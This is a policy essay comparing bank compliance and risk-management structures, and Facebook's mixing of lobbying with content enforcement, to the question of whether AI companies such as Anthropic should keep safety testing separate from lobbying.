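The guidance protects the chief risk officer even more strongly. The board or its risk committee approves this officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. The officer reports directly to the directors and can meet them without executives present. If the bank removes the officer, it should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

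A footnote in the governance chapter describes a problem that AI companies share. A chief risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans learns a lot about them, but may later have to criticize a loan he approved. Some banks have therefore found it better to let this officer veto loans but not approve them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so might find it awkward to report later that it wasn't.

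In its guidance, the Basel Committee wants compliance officers to work closely with the business units, because they are then more likely to notice problems early. It tries to protect their judgment through their duties, pay and access to the board, rather than by requiring chaperones or limiting what people can discuss, as the Global Settlement does. This makes sense because compliance officers can't do their job without information from inside the bank, such as what the traders are doing, while a stock analyst can learn much of what he needs from a company's public accounts.

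### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

Companies have long disagreed about whether compliance should be part of the legal department, under the general counsel, the company's top lawyer. The Basel Committee accepts either arrangement. It notes that in some banks the lawyers advise managers on what the rules mean, while a separate compliance department checks whether employees follow them.

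There are good reasons to combine the compliance and legal departments. Compliance officers constantly have to interpret laws, and a general counsel usually has more influence over the chief executive than a head of compliance does. Employees may also speak more freely if the law keeps their conversations with the company's lawyers confidential.

Having a compliance officer report to a lawyer is a problem because the lawyer's job is to defend the company. Suppose a compliance officer checks 200 customer accounts, finds that 12 lack the required proof of identity, and wants to check the other 10,000. A lawyer who is preparing the bank's reply to a regulator might advise her to wait, because anything she finds could be used against the bank. That advice could be honest and even sensible, but she can't easily ignore it if the lawyer is also her boss.

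This is probably the closest banks come to the problem of combining safety enforcement with lobbying. A general counsel and a head of policy both must present the company in the best light to government officials, and both might prefer that a colleague not look for problems at an inconvenient time.

Direct access to the board helps, because a head of compliance who disagrees with the general counsel can take the dispute to the directors. But she might hesitate if the general counsel sets her pay. The Basel Committee wants compliance officers who work in a trading or lending unit to report to the head of compliance as well as to their local manager. It considers a second reporting line unnecessary for those in the legal department, because it counts that department as independent. But the department's lawyers, though independent of the bank's sales, are responsible for its legal defense.

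### Did banks with powerful risk managers do better in the crisis?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether strong risk management made a difference. They studied the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks, and used their annual reports and other filings to score each one for every year from 1999 to 2007. The score had five ingredients:

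- whether the chief risk officer was an executive officer of the company
- whether this officer was among its five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included at least one director from outside management with banking experience
- whether that committee met more often than the average risk committee

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, combined the five variables into one number, the Risk Management Index. It calculates the weights from patterns in the data, so the researchers didn't have to decide which variable was most important.

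Many of the companies gave risk management little prominence. The chief risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. In 77% of cases, no outside director on the risk committee had any banking experience.

Companies with high scores in 2006, just before the crisis, fared better in 2007 and 2008. They held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities, which caused many banks' losses, and traded fewer derivatives. A smaller share of their loans went bad. Their stock prices also held up somewhat better, but that result was weaker.

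Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each company with itself in other years over the whole period from 2000 to 2008. After a company's score rose, it tended to have less risk the following year. For each standard deviation that the score rose, the company's share-price losses on the stock market's worst 5% of days shrank by 0.62 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Two other measures of risk fell by 0.43 and 0.6 standard deviations.

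Ellul and Yerramilli describe a similar result from a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which found that borrowers were less likely to default on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay.

### Strong risk managers or cautious banks?

These results don't prove that powerful risk managers made the banks safer. A cautious bank might both avoid risky mortgages and pay its chief risk officer well, so the officer's high pay could be a result of the bank's caution rather than a cause of it. But a bank that takes big risks has more reason to hire a strong risk manager, which could make risk managers look less useful than they are.

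Comparing each company with itself removes the effect of permanent differences, such as a bank's long-standing caution. It doesn't help if a cautious new chief executive cuts back on risky loans and promotes the chief risk officer at about the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used information from at least three years earlier to isolate the part of each company's score that its past could predict. Higher scores still went with lower risk, which is reassuring. But the method assumes that the older information isn't connected to current risk in some other way, and a lasting change in a bank's culture could break that assumption.

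This study is also hard to use as an argument for independence, because its index mostly measures power. None of the index's five components records whom the chief risk officer reports to. The researchers did collect data on whether the main risk committee of managers reported to the board or to the chief executive. Because those data were missing for about a quarter of the observations, they used them only in an alternative version of the index, as a check on their results.

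The study suggests that a bank benefits when its chief risk officer is important and its directors pay attention. It doesn't show what would happen if a bank changed only the officer's reporting line. It therefore didn't really test what an AI company would be doing if it moved a junior safety team away from its lobbyists without giving the team more influence.

### When a veto isn't enough

Even an independent risk manager who can veto any trade may not prevent bad ones. In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar used a mathematical model to work out when this happens. A trader proposes one of two investments, and the risk manager approves or rejects it. One investment is riskier than the other. Each pays off under different market conditions, and an imperfect forecast suggests which conditions are coming. The trader shares in the profits but not the losses, so she prefers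 the riskier investment.

An independent risk manager has no such preference, so he is more likely to approve whichever investment fits the forecast. The trader knows this, which gives her a reason to propose that one. But if the riskier investment pays her enough, she will propose it every time and hope he approves it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the veto helps. Suppose the forecast favors the safer investment, and the trader gets a $100,000 bonus if she chooses it and it succeeds. In a simple version of the model, an independent risk manager's chance of approving an investment equals its chance of success. If the forecast is right 60% of the time, following it earns the trader 60% × 60% × $100,000, or $36,000 on average. Choosing the riskier investment earns her an average of 40% × 40%, or 16%, of the bonus she would get if it succeeded. So she follows the forecast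 as long as the bonus for the riskier investment is below $225,000.

The table gives this limit for two forecasts and three kinds of oversight. A higher limit makes it harder for a big bonus to tempt the trader.

| | Forecast right 60% of the time | Forecast right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No risk manager | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Independent risk manager | $225,000 | $900,000 |
| Risk manager who gains twice as much from the riskier investment | $112,500 | $450,000 |

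The independent risk manager always helps, but much more when the forecast is good. With a poor forecast, he can't tell a bad proposal from a good one reliably enough to discourage the trader. A risk manager who shares in the gains from the riskier investment is less useful, and with the poor forecast he is worse than no risk manager, because he approves the wrong investment more often than the right one.

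AI safety enforcers often have to rely on noisy evidence, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview. If Landier and colleagues are right, independence alone will help them less than it would help someone with clearer evidence.

A trader might also win over the risk manager by offering him a well-paid job on the trading floor, or hinting at one, in return for a lenient decision. She can offer more when she stands to gain more from the decision. An AI company could have the same problem if its safety staff saw the policy department as the way to a better career.

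As a remedy, Landier and colleagues suggest that the bank charge more to fund an investment when the available information counts against it, which gives the risk manager a stronger reason to reject it. In their model, a high enough charge always works. But real banks often use market prices to set these charges, which fails if the whole market is underestimating the risk.

### UBS, Société Générale and Freddie Mac

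The Swiss bank UBS made roughly this mistake before the crisis. In a report to shareholders on its losses from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, UBS admitted that its traders got cheap funding because the bank passed its low borrowing rates on to its business units without adjusting for how risky their activities were. It also concluded that its risk controls had been "insufficiently robust". According to Landier and colleagues, the economist René Stulz cited the report as evidence that information about risk had reached top management very inefficiently.

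In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of about $7.7 billion, which it blamed on unauthorized bets by the trader Jérôme Kerviel. Its internal inquiry described collusion by an employee in the middle office, which processes and checks trades. Kerviel had once worked in the back office, so he also had experience with the bank's controls. Landier and colleagues treat the case as an example of collusion making independent controls less effective, though the passage they quote contains no evidence that anyone offered the employee a reward.

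David Andrukonis, the risk manager at Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from banks, tried to warn senior managers about subprime loans and Alt-A loans, a category between subprime and ordinary mortgages. They went ahead with the purchases anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli use his experience to illustrate how risk managers can be unable to restrain executives. He seems to have understood the danger already, so he needed the power to stop the purchases, or directors who would listen, more than he needed better information.

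Such stories are easy to find after a crisis, and a large loss doesn't prove that the risk managers failed. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2022) distinguishes misjudging a risk from understanding it, accepting it for good reasons, and being unlucky. To judge the risk managers, we would need to know what they told the executives beforehand. Freddie Mac's risk managers gave a warning, which is stronger evidence than the size of any bank's losses.

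### Where do lobbyists fit in?

The Basel Committee doesn't require banks to separate compliance from lobbying. Its chapter on compliance never mentions lobbying or government affairs, and neither do its principles for risk managers and internal auditors. The Committee also allows compliance officers to deal with regulators and standard setters, which could mean explaining the bank's procedures or arguing about a proposed rule.

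Some of the committee's general principles would still apply. Compliance officers should avoid other duties that could create a conflict of interest, which might include lobbying. The head of compliance also shouldn't hold a second executive job, so the same person shouldn't run both compliance and lobbying, at least at a large bank.

But the guidance on reporting lines doesn't clearly separate compliance from lobbying. Under it, a head of compliance who isn't part of senior management should report to an executive without direct responsibility for a business line. Lobbying doesn't bring in revenue directly, so the government affairs department probably isn't a business line. A bank could therefore have its head of compliance report to its chief lobbyist, or to a general counsel who supervises both, and still follow the guidance. National rules may be stricter, but an AI company that copied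 only the international principles could put its safety enforcers under its head of policy.

This gap may not matter much at a bank, because lobbyists rarely care about a particular loan or trade. A trader's whole bonus might depend on one deal, but a lobbyist trying to change mortgage rules gains little from any single mortgage. At an AI company, one model can attract a legislature's attention, so a lobbyist has more reason to care how the safety enforcers judge it.

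### Do regulators go easier on banks that lobby?

Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, studied US commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. For example, if regulators would act against 20 out of 1,000 banks that didn't lobby, they would act against about 11 out of 1,000 similar banks that did.

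Lambert found that the banks that lobby took more risk and performed worse than the others, and concluded that the results fit regulatory capture better than the idea that lobbying informs regulators. If lobbying let banks explain themselves and regulators then dropped cases against the harmless ones, we wouldn't expect the banks that lobby to be especially dangerous.

Risky banks also have more reason to lobby, because they are more likely to get into trouble. Lambert tried to address such problems with instrumental variables, a method that looks for outside influences on whether a bank lobbies and checks whether enforcement changes with them. The approach is reasonable, but it works only if those influences have no other connection to enforcement. The Cato Institute's summary of the research, *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, acknowledges that it is hard to rule out information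 as part of the explanation.

This research is about lobbyists' influence on the government. Lambert didn't compare banks that separated compliance officers from lobbyists with banks that didn't, so we can't infer from the 44.7% figure whether separating them would help.

Lobbying could also weaken internal enforcement indirectly. A compliance officer's best argument is often that the regulator will punish the bank if it doesn't listen to her. If the bank's lobbyists have made punishment less likely, executives have less reason to do what she asks. This could happen even if she had never met a lobbyist, and changing her reporting line would not prevent it.

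### How far does the comparison with AI go?

AI safety enforcers have less outside support than bank compliance officers. After OpenAI's head of safety left, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company still had a preparedness team. A bank's supervisor would expect to hear why the head of compliance was leaving, and could ask who had taken over the work.

Bank compliance officers also enforce many rules that someone else wrote. If a bank's lobbyists dislike a law, they have to persuade a legislature to change it, and the compliance officers keep enforcing it until then. An AI company largely writes its own safety framework. A policy executive who dislikes part of it can try to persuade a few colleagues to rewrite it, although at Anthropic the board would have to approve the change. Protecting the enforcers from lobbyists would be of limited use if the lobbyists could help write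 the rules.

In that respect, safety enforcers are more like risk managers, who have to judge how much danger is acceptable. But risk managers can learn from their mistakes more easily. A bank makes thousands of loans and can compare how many it expected to go bad with how many did, as the Basel Committee recommends. Nobody can check a prediction about AI catastrophes in that way, so an enforcer might be too lenient for years without anyone noticing.

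Shareholders may also have less reason to support safety enforcers at an AI company than risk managers at a bank. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management gave investors better returns for the risk they took, which makes sense because a bank that avoids bad loans saves its owners money. But if an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the company, and any losses to investors would be only a small part of the harm.

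Finally, traders nearly always want a bank's risk managers to say yes, but an AI company's lobbyists can want either answer from its safety enforcers. Rules against tying enforcers' pay to sales wouldn't address that pressure. The protections that let a chief risk officer stand up to any executive would be more useful, especially the board's control over the officer's dismissal and pay. But they would help little if the directors themselves cared more about winning a political fight than about an inconvenient test result.

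## What happened at Facebook, where lobbyists had a say in enforcing content rules?

Facebook is the closest precedent for an AI company that combines safety enforcement with lobbying. Its lobbying department also helped write the rules on what users could post, and helped decide what to do when powerful people broke them. The people applying pressure at Facebook wanted to keep governments friendly, whereas those who pressured analysts and risk managers at the banks wanted to bring in revenue. Leaked documents and press reports show that political worries affected particular decisions at Facebook, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happened, or whether a company with separate departments did better.

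### Who decided what stayed up

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, publishes rules called the Community Standards, including a ban on hate speech. Lobbyists have nothing to do with most decisions under these rules. The company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when they were studied by the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions. Only about 0.01% of flagged content went through a program called cross-check to staff who could weigh the context and make exceptions, according to the board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*.

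Facebook's lobbyists influenced enforcement in sensitive cases, such as posts by politicians. An AI company releases only a few frontier models a year, so most of its release decisions could be sensitive.

At Facebook, a content policy team wrote the rules and a public policy team dealt with governments, but both belonged to one policy organization. Job titles also overlapped. Neil Potts, who had led the development of the Community Standards, had the title Public Policy Director, according to Santa Clara University's *Neil Potts*. One of his former employees, who helped write and carry out content policies, told the US House January 6th Committee that they also dealt with the public policy team.

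Senior lobbyists took part in the biggest decisions. On the evening of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg held a call with three executives, including Joel Kaplan, who ran US public policy, and Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs. The group suspended Donald Trump's account for 24 hours, according to Fortune (2022). So involving lobbyists didn't always lead to a lenient decision, though offending Trump was less risky because he had only two weeks left in office.

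### The India case

By March 2020, Facebook's content staff had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had broken the company's hate-speech rules. They had also concluded that he qualified as "dangerous", a label that takes into account what a person does outside Facebook. In posts and public appearances, Singh had said that Rohingya Muslim immigrants should be shot, called Muslims traitors, and threatened to raze mosques. The staff wanted to ban him permanently because they thought his words could lead to violence.

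Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, opposed applying the rules to Singh and at least three other Hindu nationalist individuals and groups, Purnell and Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that August. Their article, *Facebook's Hate-Speech Rules Collide With Indian Politics*, was based on interviews with current and former employees. They wrote that Das told staff that punishing politicians from Modi's party would hurt Facebook's business in India. Her job included lobbying the Indian government, and a former employee said she also oversaw a team that decided what content to allow, according to The Quint.

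Facebook had a lot to lose in India. Biswas noted in *Is Facebook favouring the ruling BJP in India?* that India was Facebook's biggest market, with more than 340 million users, and that the company had just announced a $5.7 billion investment in Jio, an Indian mobile internet company. The Indian government had also shown it would act against foreign technology companies, having blocked a Facebook-backed internet service in 2016 and banned TikTok in June 2020.

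Facebook spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said her opposition wasn't the "sole factor" in letting Singh stay. In a message to employees, quoted from leaked documents in the Harvard case study *Integrity or Influence?*, managers in India called the claim that political affiliations influenced decisions "inaccurate and without merit". They said the team handling dangerous individuals routinely asked the India policy team for its views, but that this was "just one input". A year later, the head of Facebook India also denied that Das had vetoed action, according to Scroll.in's *Facebook India head rejects report of executive not taking action* (2021).

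The managers' message is hard to reconcile with Stone's statement. If political fallout was one factor among several, then politics had some influence.

Many employees weren't satisfied. One pointed out that the decision on Singh had already taken six months, while India's competition regulator had approved the Jio investment in two. Members of a group for Muslim employees wrote to the company's leaders that many of them considered a structure "combining content policy and government affairs" to be "fundamentally flawed".

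According to Fortune (2020), Facebook deleted some of the posts only after the *Journal* asked about them. It banned Singh on September 3, less than three weeks after the article appeared. Das resigned on October 27, officially to pursue public service.

It is therefore well established that a lobbyist objected for political reasons and that Singh stayed on Facebook for more than five months after the content staff wanted him gone. It is less certain that her objection caused the delay, because other departments also gave advice, which Facebook hasn't published. But Facebook banned him very quickly once the story was public, which suggests that it already had enough evidence against him.

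Das's politics complicate the case. A second *Journal* article quoted internal messages from 2012 to 2014 in which she supported Modi's campaign, though Facebook said they were taken out of context. If she protected Singh because she liked his party, someone with the same opinions in a separate content department could have done the same. However, a company that wants a good relationship with the ruling party has a reason to hire lobbyists close to it, so her politics and her job may not have been separate explanations.

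### What the internal documents described

India was one of several examples in *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo that a Facebook employee posted while leaving the company in late 2020. According to the memo, Facebook routinely consulted its public policy and communications teams when enforcing rules, writing new ones, and designing the algorithms that choose what users see. These teams often blocked changes that could hurt powerful political actors.

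The most detailed example began in 2019, when the organization Live Action posted a video about whether abortion is medically necessary. A fact-checking group rated its claim false, and Facebook labeled the video accordingly. Republican senators complained. Facebook then declared the video ineligible for fact-checking, using a draft policy it never formally released. Facebook also complained to the international fact-checking network that the checkers had ties to advocacy groups. The network agreed that the checkers should have disclosed those ties, but upheld their rating.

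Facebook had a fair point about disclosure, but its normal rules would not have exempted the video. It made the exception after people who could regulate the company complained.

The memo also described penalties for publishers that repeatedly spread misinformation. In early 2020, public policy staff challenged many of these penalties, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart and PragerU, and Facebook reversed them. In one request, staff warned that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had already complained publicly about bias. This looks like favoritism, but conservative publishers may also have received more of the penalties. To judge whether it was favoritism, we would need to know how many publishers of each kind Facebook had penalized and how strong the evidence was against each.

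The author proposed a firewall that would keep public policy staff from making decisions about enforcing existing rules. The staff could still maintain relationships with politicians and explain Facebook's decisions to them.

Part of the argument was that politicians who want special treatment will ask a company's lobbyists for it, and Facebook's lobbyists had enough influence over content decisions to help. A lobbyist without that influence could truthfully say the decision wasn't hers. The same might be true at an AI company if a senator told its lobbyists that a model should, or shouldn't, be released before an election.

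Some colleagues disagreed. One feared that following the recommendations could "hasten our own demise" and so end the good that Facebook did. Another thought that Facebook already censored too much and that fact-checkers had political motives of their own. As the second objection suggests, keeping lobbyists out of a decision doesn't make the remaining people neutral.

The memo is good evidence that these disputes took place, because its author worked at Facebook and quoted internal messages. But the author was a critic who had collected examples to support an argument, so the memo is poor evidence of how common the disputes were.

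### Stamos's argument for separate bosses

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, publicly criticized the structure in May 2020, three months before the India story. He wrote that one organization was responsible for "both the rules of the platform and keeping governments happy". His main reason was that employees find it hard to apply abstract principles to a politician's posts if their performance reviews depend on whether politicians regulate, investigate or prosecute their employer. Politicians also make concrete demands, while there may be nobody in particular to speak up for the principle.

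Stamos thought the problem was worse outside the United States. He wrote that Facebook generally hired its local policy heads from the ruling party and rarely from disadvantaged ethnic groups, religions or castes, so its decisions tended to favor the powerful.

He suggested giving each goal its own vice president, and hoped the one arguing for principle would win more than half of the disputes. He didn't expect this to end the conflict. But two vice presidents who disagree have to argue in front of their boss, while one responsible for both goals can settle the matter privately. As with Dewatripont and Tirole's partisan investigators, someone still has to judge fairly between them. At Facebook that person was sometimes Zuckerberg, who had his own reasons to keep governments happy.

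Facebook employees made similar arguments. In June 2020, the engineering lead for civic integrity, which dealt with political content, wanted to separate the two functions because the same people had to "simultaneously optimize for two goals". Another employee had heard from many content policy team members that they felt pressure to make recommendations policymakers would like.

### How Twitter divided the jobs

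Twitter had separate reporting lines for public policy and content policy, according to an employee's comment on the Facebook memo. "This is possible, we have simply chosen not to do it that way," the employee wrote. The employee didn't explain in the comment how far up the separation went or how much the two departments talked to each other.

If the comment is right, separate reporting lines were practical at a large social media company, but that doesn't show that Twitter made better decisions than Facebook. Both companies suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol, so the best-known decision of the period doesn't help us choose between the two structures.

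Politicians often post the same message on several platforms, much as analysts at different banks rate the same stock. Researchers might have been able to take identical posts that broke both companies' rules and compare how quickly each company removed them, and whether the gap was larger for politicians in power than for the opposition. There seems to be no such study, and even a careful one would have to account for differences in the companies' rules, their executives' opinions and the number of moderators they employed.

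The number of moderators could matter a lot. Leaked documents from 2021 show that Facebook lacked moderators and software that could handle local languages in India and other countries outside the United States. It would have missed a lot of hate speech there even without lobbyists. But this shortage can't explain the Singh case, because staff had already found his posts and decided that they broke the rules.

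### One voice among many

Facebook said in its defense that policy staff gave advice alongside several other departments and didn't have the final say. It said they also supplied translations, social and political context, and an understanding of how regulators might react. A moderator in another country might not know, for example, that an ordinary word is an insult to a particular caste.

The memo's author replied that a separate team could provide the translation and context. Such a team could also advise on obeying local law. A lobbyist is probably best placed to advise on how to avoid annoying the government, but that is also the advice the critics most wanted to keep out.

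One reviewer among many can still have a lot of power, depending on how the reviewers' decisions are combined. Cross-check, for example, gave extra reviews to posts from selected accounts, including those of politicians, celebrities and business partners, before Facebook removed anything. A flagged post stayed up while it went through as many as four more stages of review, the third of which could include the local public policy team. If reviewers at any stage found the post acceptable, the process ended and the post remained.

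Suppose that each of the four stages has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a post that breaks the rules, and that these chances are independent. The post then has a 34% chance of staying up. A policy official who wanted to protect a politician would only have to persuade her colleagues at one stage, even if she didn't make the final decision.

Delay also helped the person who had posted, because posts get most of their views while they are new. Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. The extra reviews did prevent many mistakes. At various times, reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the flagged posts from these accounts, though those percentages include any posts cleared for political reasons as well as corrected mistakes.

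### What the Oversight Board recommended

The Oversight Board examined cross-check after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents about it in 2021. In its 2022 opinion, the board found that Meta chose which accounts cross-check would protect based partly on the seniority of the executive who would have to deal with a mistake.

The board recommended that the team reviewing posts important to human rights or the public interest should not report to public policy or government relations staff, and that business considerations should play no part in its decisions. It also recommended that public policy staff could nominate accounts for the list but should not choose them, because lobbying governments creates "unavoidable conflicting incentives".

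The board couldn't say how much harm those incentives had done. Meta had no statistically significant data on whether listed accounts received lighter penalties, and it did not show the board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It also took almost five months to provide even summary data on those accounts.

In March 2023, Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 partly, rejected five, and was still assessing one, according to an update to Clegg (2021), *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*. Clegg, then president of global affairs, was in charge of lobbying and was also speaking for the enforcement system.

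Meta accepted both recommendations about lobbyists only in part. It said that its Global Operations department, which has a separate reporting line from public policy, already managed the list. That department assessed accounts in three of the six categories, and the legal and partnerships teams handled the rest. But Meta would keep consulting public policy staff, as "just one of many" groups, on difficult decisions about posts. It promised to refine its safeguards against bias, but did not promise to keep business considerations out of the reviews or to change anyone's reporting line. It also pointed out that all its teams ultimately answer to the same leaders.

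So Meta kept lobbyists from managing the list but still let them advise on individual posts, which was the kind of influence at issue in the India case.

### Meta since 2025

In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta relaxed its content rules. Zuckerberg announced the change, and Kaplan, by then chief global affairs officer, explained in a post that the rules had become "too restrictive and too prone to over-enforcement" and that Meta was dropping some restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. On the same day, Zuckerberg said that Meta could resist censorship around the world only with the US government's support, according to Tech Policy Press.

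The timing made it easy to suspect that Meta had changed its rules to please the new administration, but Kaplan may simply have believed in the new rules. *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) reports that, according to his associates, he had long argued for free expression within the company, even when that was unpopular. Because Kaplan was explaining the rules while serving as Meta's top lobbyist, outsiders had no good way to tell whether he believed in them or was lobbying.

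Kaplan will leave in 2027. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, will take on external affairs, and C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, will gain policy responsibilities. It isn't clear whether either of them will oversee the content rules. If Mahoney does, Meta will face the same problem as a bank whose compliance officers report to the general counsel.

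## What is gained by keeping safety enforcement and lobbying together?

When the same people test models and lobby, lawmakers can hear about a model's dangers from someone who has seen them, and the company can prepare for new laws earlier. Combining the jobs also makes better use of scarce experts and may give a small safety team a powerful ally. Most of these benefits depend on information moving between departments, which doesn't require a shared boss, but speed, informal trust and influence are harder to keep after a separation.

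### Lobbyists who know the test results

A lobbyist cut off from the testers can mislead lawmakers by accident, by repeating outdated findings. In March 2026, Anthropic's testers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that this was no longer true of the company's newest model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

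In late March, a lobbyist who knew only the published research could have honestly told a Senate committee that Anthropic's models were poor at writing attacks. The testers probably knew by then that this was out of date.

Enforcers also learn which rules work in practice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fixed list of safety requirements can miss some of the biggest risks while unimportant requirements take up 95% of the compliance effort. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own safety framework, and that similar worries led the company to favor transparency laws over more detailed rules in 2023 and 2024. A lobbyist without that experience might have asked for a fixed list.

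This lesson is useful, but it is also convenient for a company that would have to obey the list. The 95% looks like a rough illustration rather than a measurement. Lawmakers could judge the argument better if Anthropic published which of its own requirements had wasted its staff's time.

### Enforcers who know which laws are coming

Safety enforcers can prepare for a law if they know what it will probably require. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that developers report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. A company that expected such a law could decide in advance who judges whether an incident is serious, so that this isn't still in dispute as the 15-day deadline approaches.

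Lobbyists often know which parts of a bill are likely to become law, which is hard to tell from the text. This knowledge is increasingly relevant to testers, because their work now helps the company comply with the law as well as with its own rules. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card covers tests under both the company's scaling policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53.

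### Scarce experts and powerful allies

Few people understand both frontier models and government. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that the Anthropic Institute started with about 30 people from three teams, only one of which was the red team. The blogger Simon Willison noticed that the red team's leader, Logan Graham, had advised the British prime minister, then Boris Johnson, on science and technology policy. A company that strictly separated safety enforcement from lobbying could use Graham's experience with models or his experience with government, but not both.

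A safety team might also have more influence if it belongs to a strong policy department. In February 2025, when Anthropic's red team was still part of Policy, five of its members learned that a coming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the results for hours but still couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed its release by ten days, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarizing an investigation by *TIME*.

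*Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) described Anthropic's red team as unique among AI companies because its mandate was both to evaluate models and to publicize the findings widely. A policy department is a natural place for such a team because policy executives benefit when the findings get attention. According to Goldman's headline, the publicity also improves Anthropic's reputation for safety.

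It is unclear whether being part of Policy helped the red team get the delay. An alarming result about biological weapons might have delayed the model regardless of where the testers reported. The team's findings also led to a much bigger act of restraint soon after it left Policy. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks was one of the main reasons for not releasing it generally.

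Jack Clark, who had led Policy, took charge of the Institute when the red team moved there. The move separated the team from the lobbyists but let it keep a powerful ally, whose support may have mattered more than being part of Policy.

### How Mythos changed what Anthropic asked for

Before June 2026, Anthropic mostly lobbied for transparency. It supported three laws about disclosing safety practices: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. In June it called for binding rules that would require outsiders to test the most powerful models and let the government block the release of dangerous ones. Amodei called Mythos Preview "perhaps the most emblematic example" of the evidence that had made AI's power and risks undeniable.

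The testers first made their findings public in their own report, on April 7. Carlini and colleagues wrote that engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. The testers also called on the industry to take urgent action, so they were already doing some advocacy.

Anthropic briefed senior government officials on the model's full capabilities before giving it to anyone outside the company, according to an unnamed Anthropic official cited in Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Those briefed included staff at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Clark later confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about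 Mythos AI model* (2026). Neither Clark nor the unnamed official seems to have said whether testers or lobbyists gave the briefings.

The step from the testers to the people who wrote the June proposals is the least documented. The *Advanced AI Framework* names no authors. In his essay, Amodei thanks nine people by name for their comments, along with "many of the staff at Anthropic", who may or may not include the red team.

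The testers' experience seems to have influenced the proposals. In April they reported that more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. In June Anthropic asked the government to fund its cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of flaws and to deal with each in under seven days. A lobbyist who knew nothing about the tests would probably not have thought to ask for that, but the April report was public, so a lobbyist could have learned about the backlog from it.

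The case is therefore good evidence that test findings can improve lobbying, but little evidence that testers and lobbyists need to share a department. The red team had left Policy three months before Anthropic published its proposals. Friendships from before the move may have helped, and Amodei still oversaw both groups. He had a say in whether to release Mythos Preview, so he would have known the findings without the lobbyists' help, and he then wrote the essay.

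The findings may have changed the politics more than Anthropic's opinions. Amodei writes that the company had long expected AI to become this powerful and had asked for transparency partly because it "felt like all that was possible". By June he thought policymakers were unusually open to stronger measures. That is a legitimate reason to ask for more, but it also means Anthropic published a frightening result when it wanted lawmakers to be concerned.

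Lawmakers didn't have to rely on Anthropic alone. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). In June, Senator Mark Warner cited testing of Mythos to argue for mandatory evaluations before release, TNW (2026) reported.

Knowing the test results also improves only some parts of a bill. The red team's tests can't settle, for example, how much state law a federal bill should override. In June, Anthropic said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposal. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

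### Three weeks in June

Two days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic faced an emergency that required both lobbyists and safety staff. Amazon had warned the administration that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models. On Friday, June 12, the government imposed export controls that led the company to take both models offline. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials arranged to meet three of the company's senior technical staff the following Monday: Graham, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Dave Orr, the head of Safeguards.

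Sarah Heck, who runs lobbying, and Tom Brown, a co-founder, led the talks, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). Brown could go through the models' behavior in detail with government specialists. The models became available again on July 1, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

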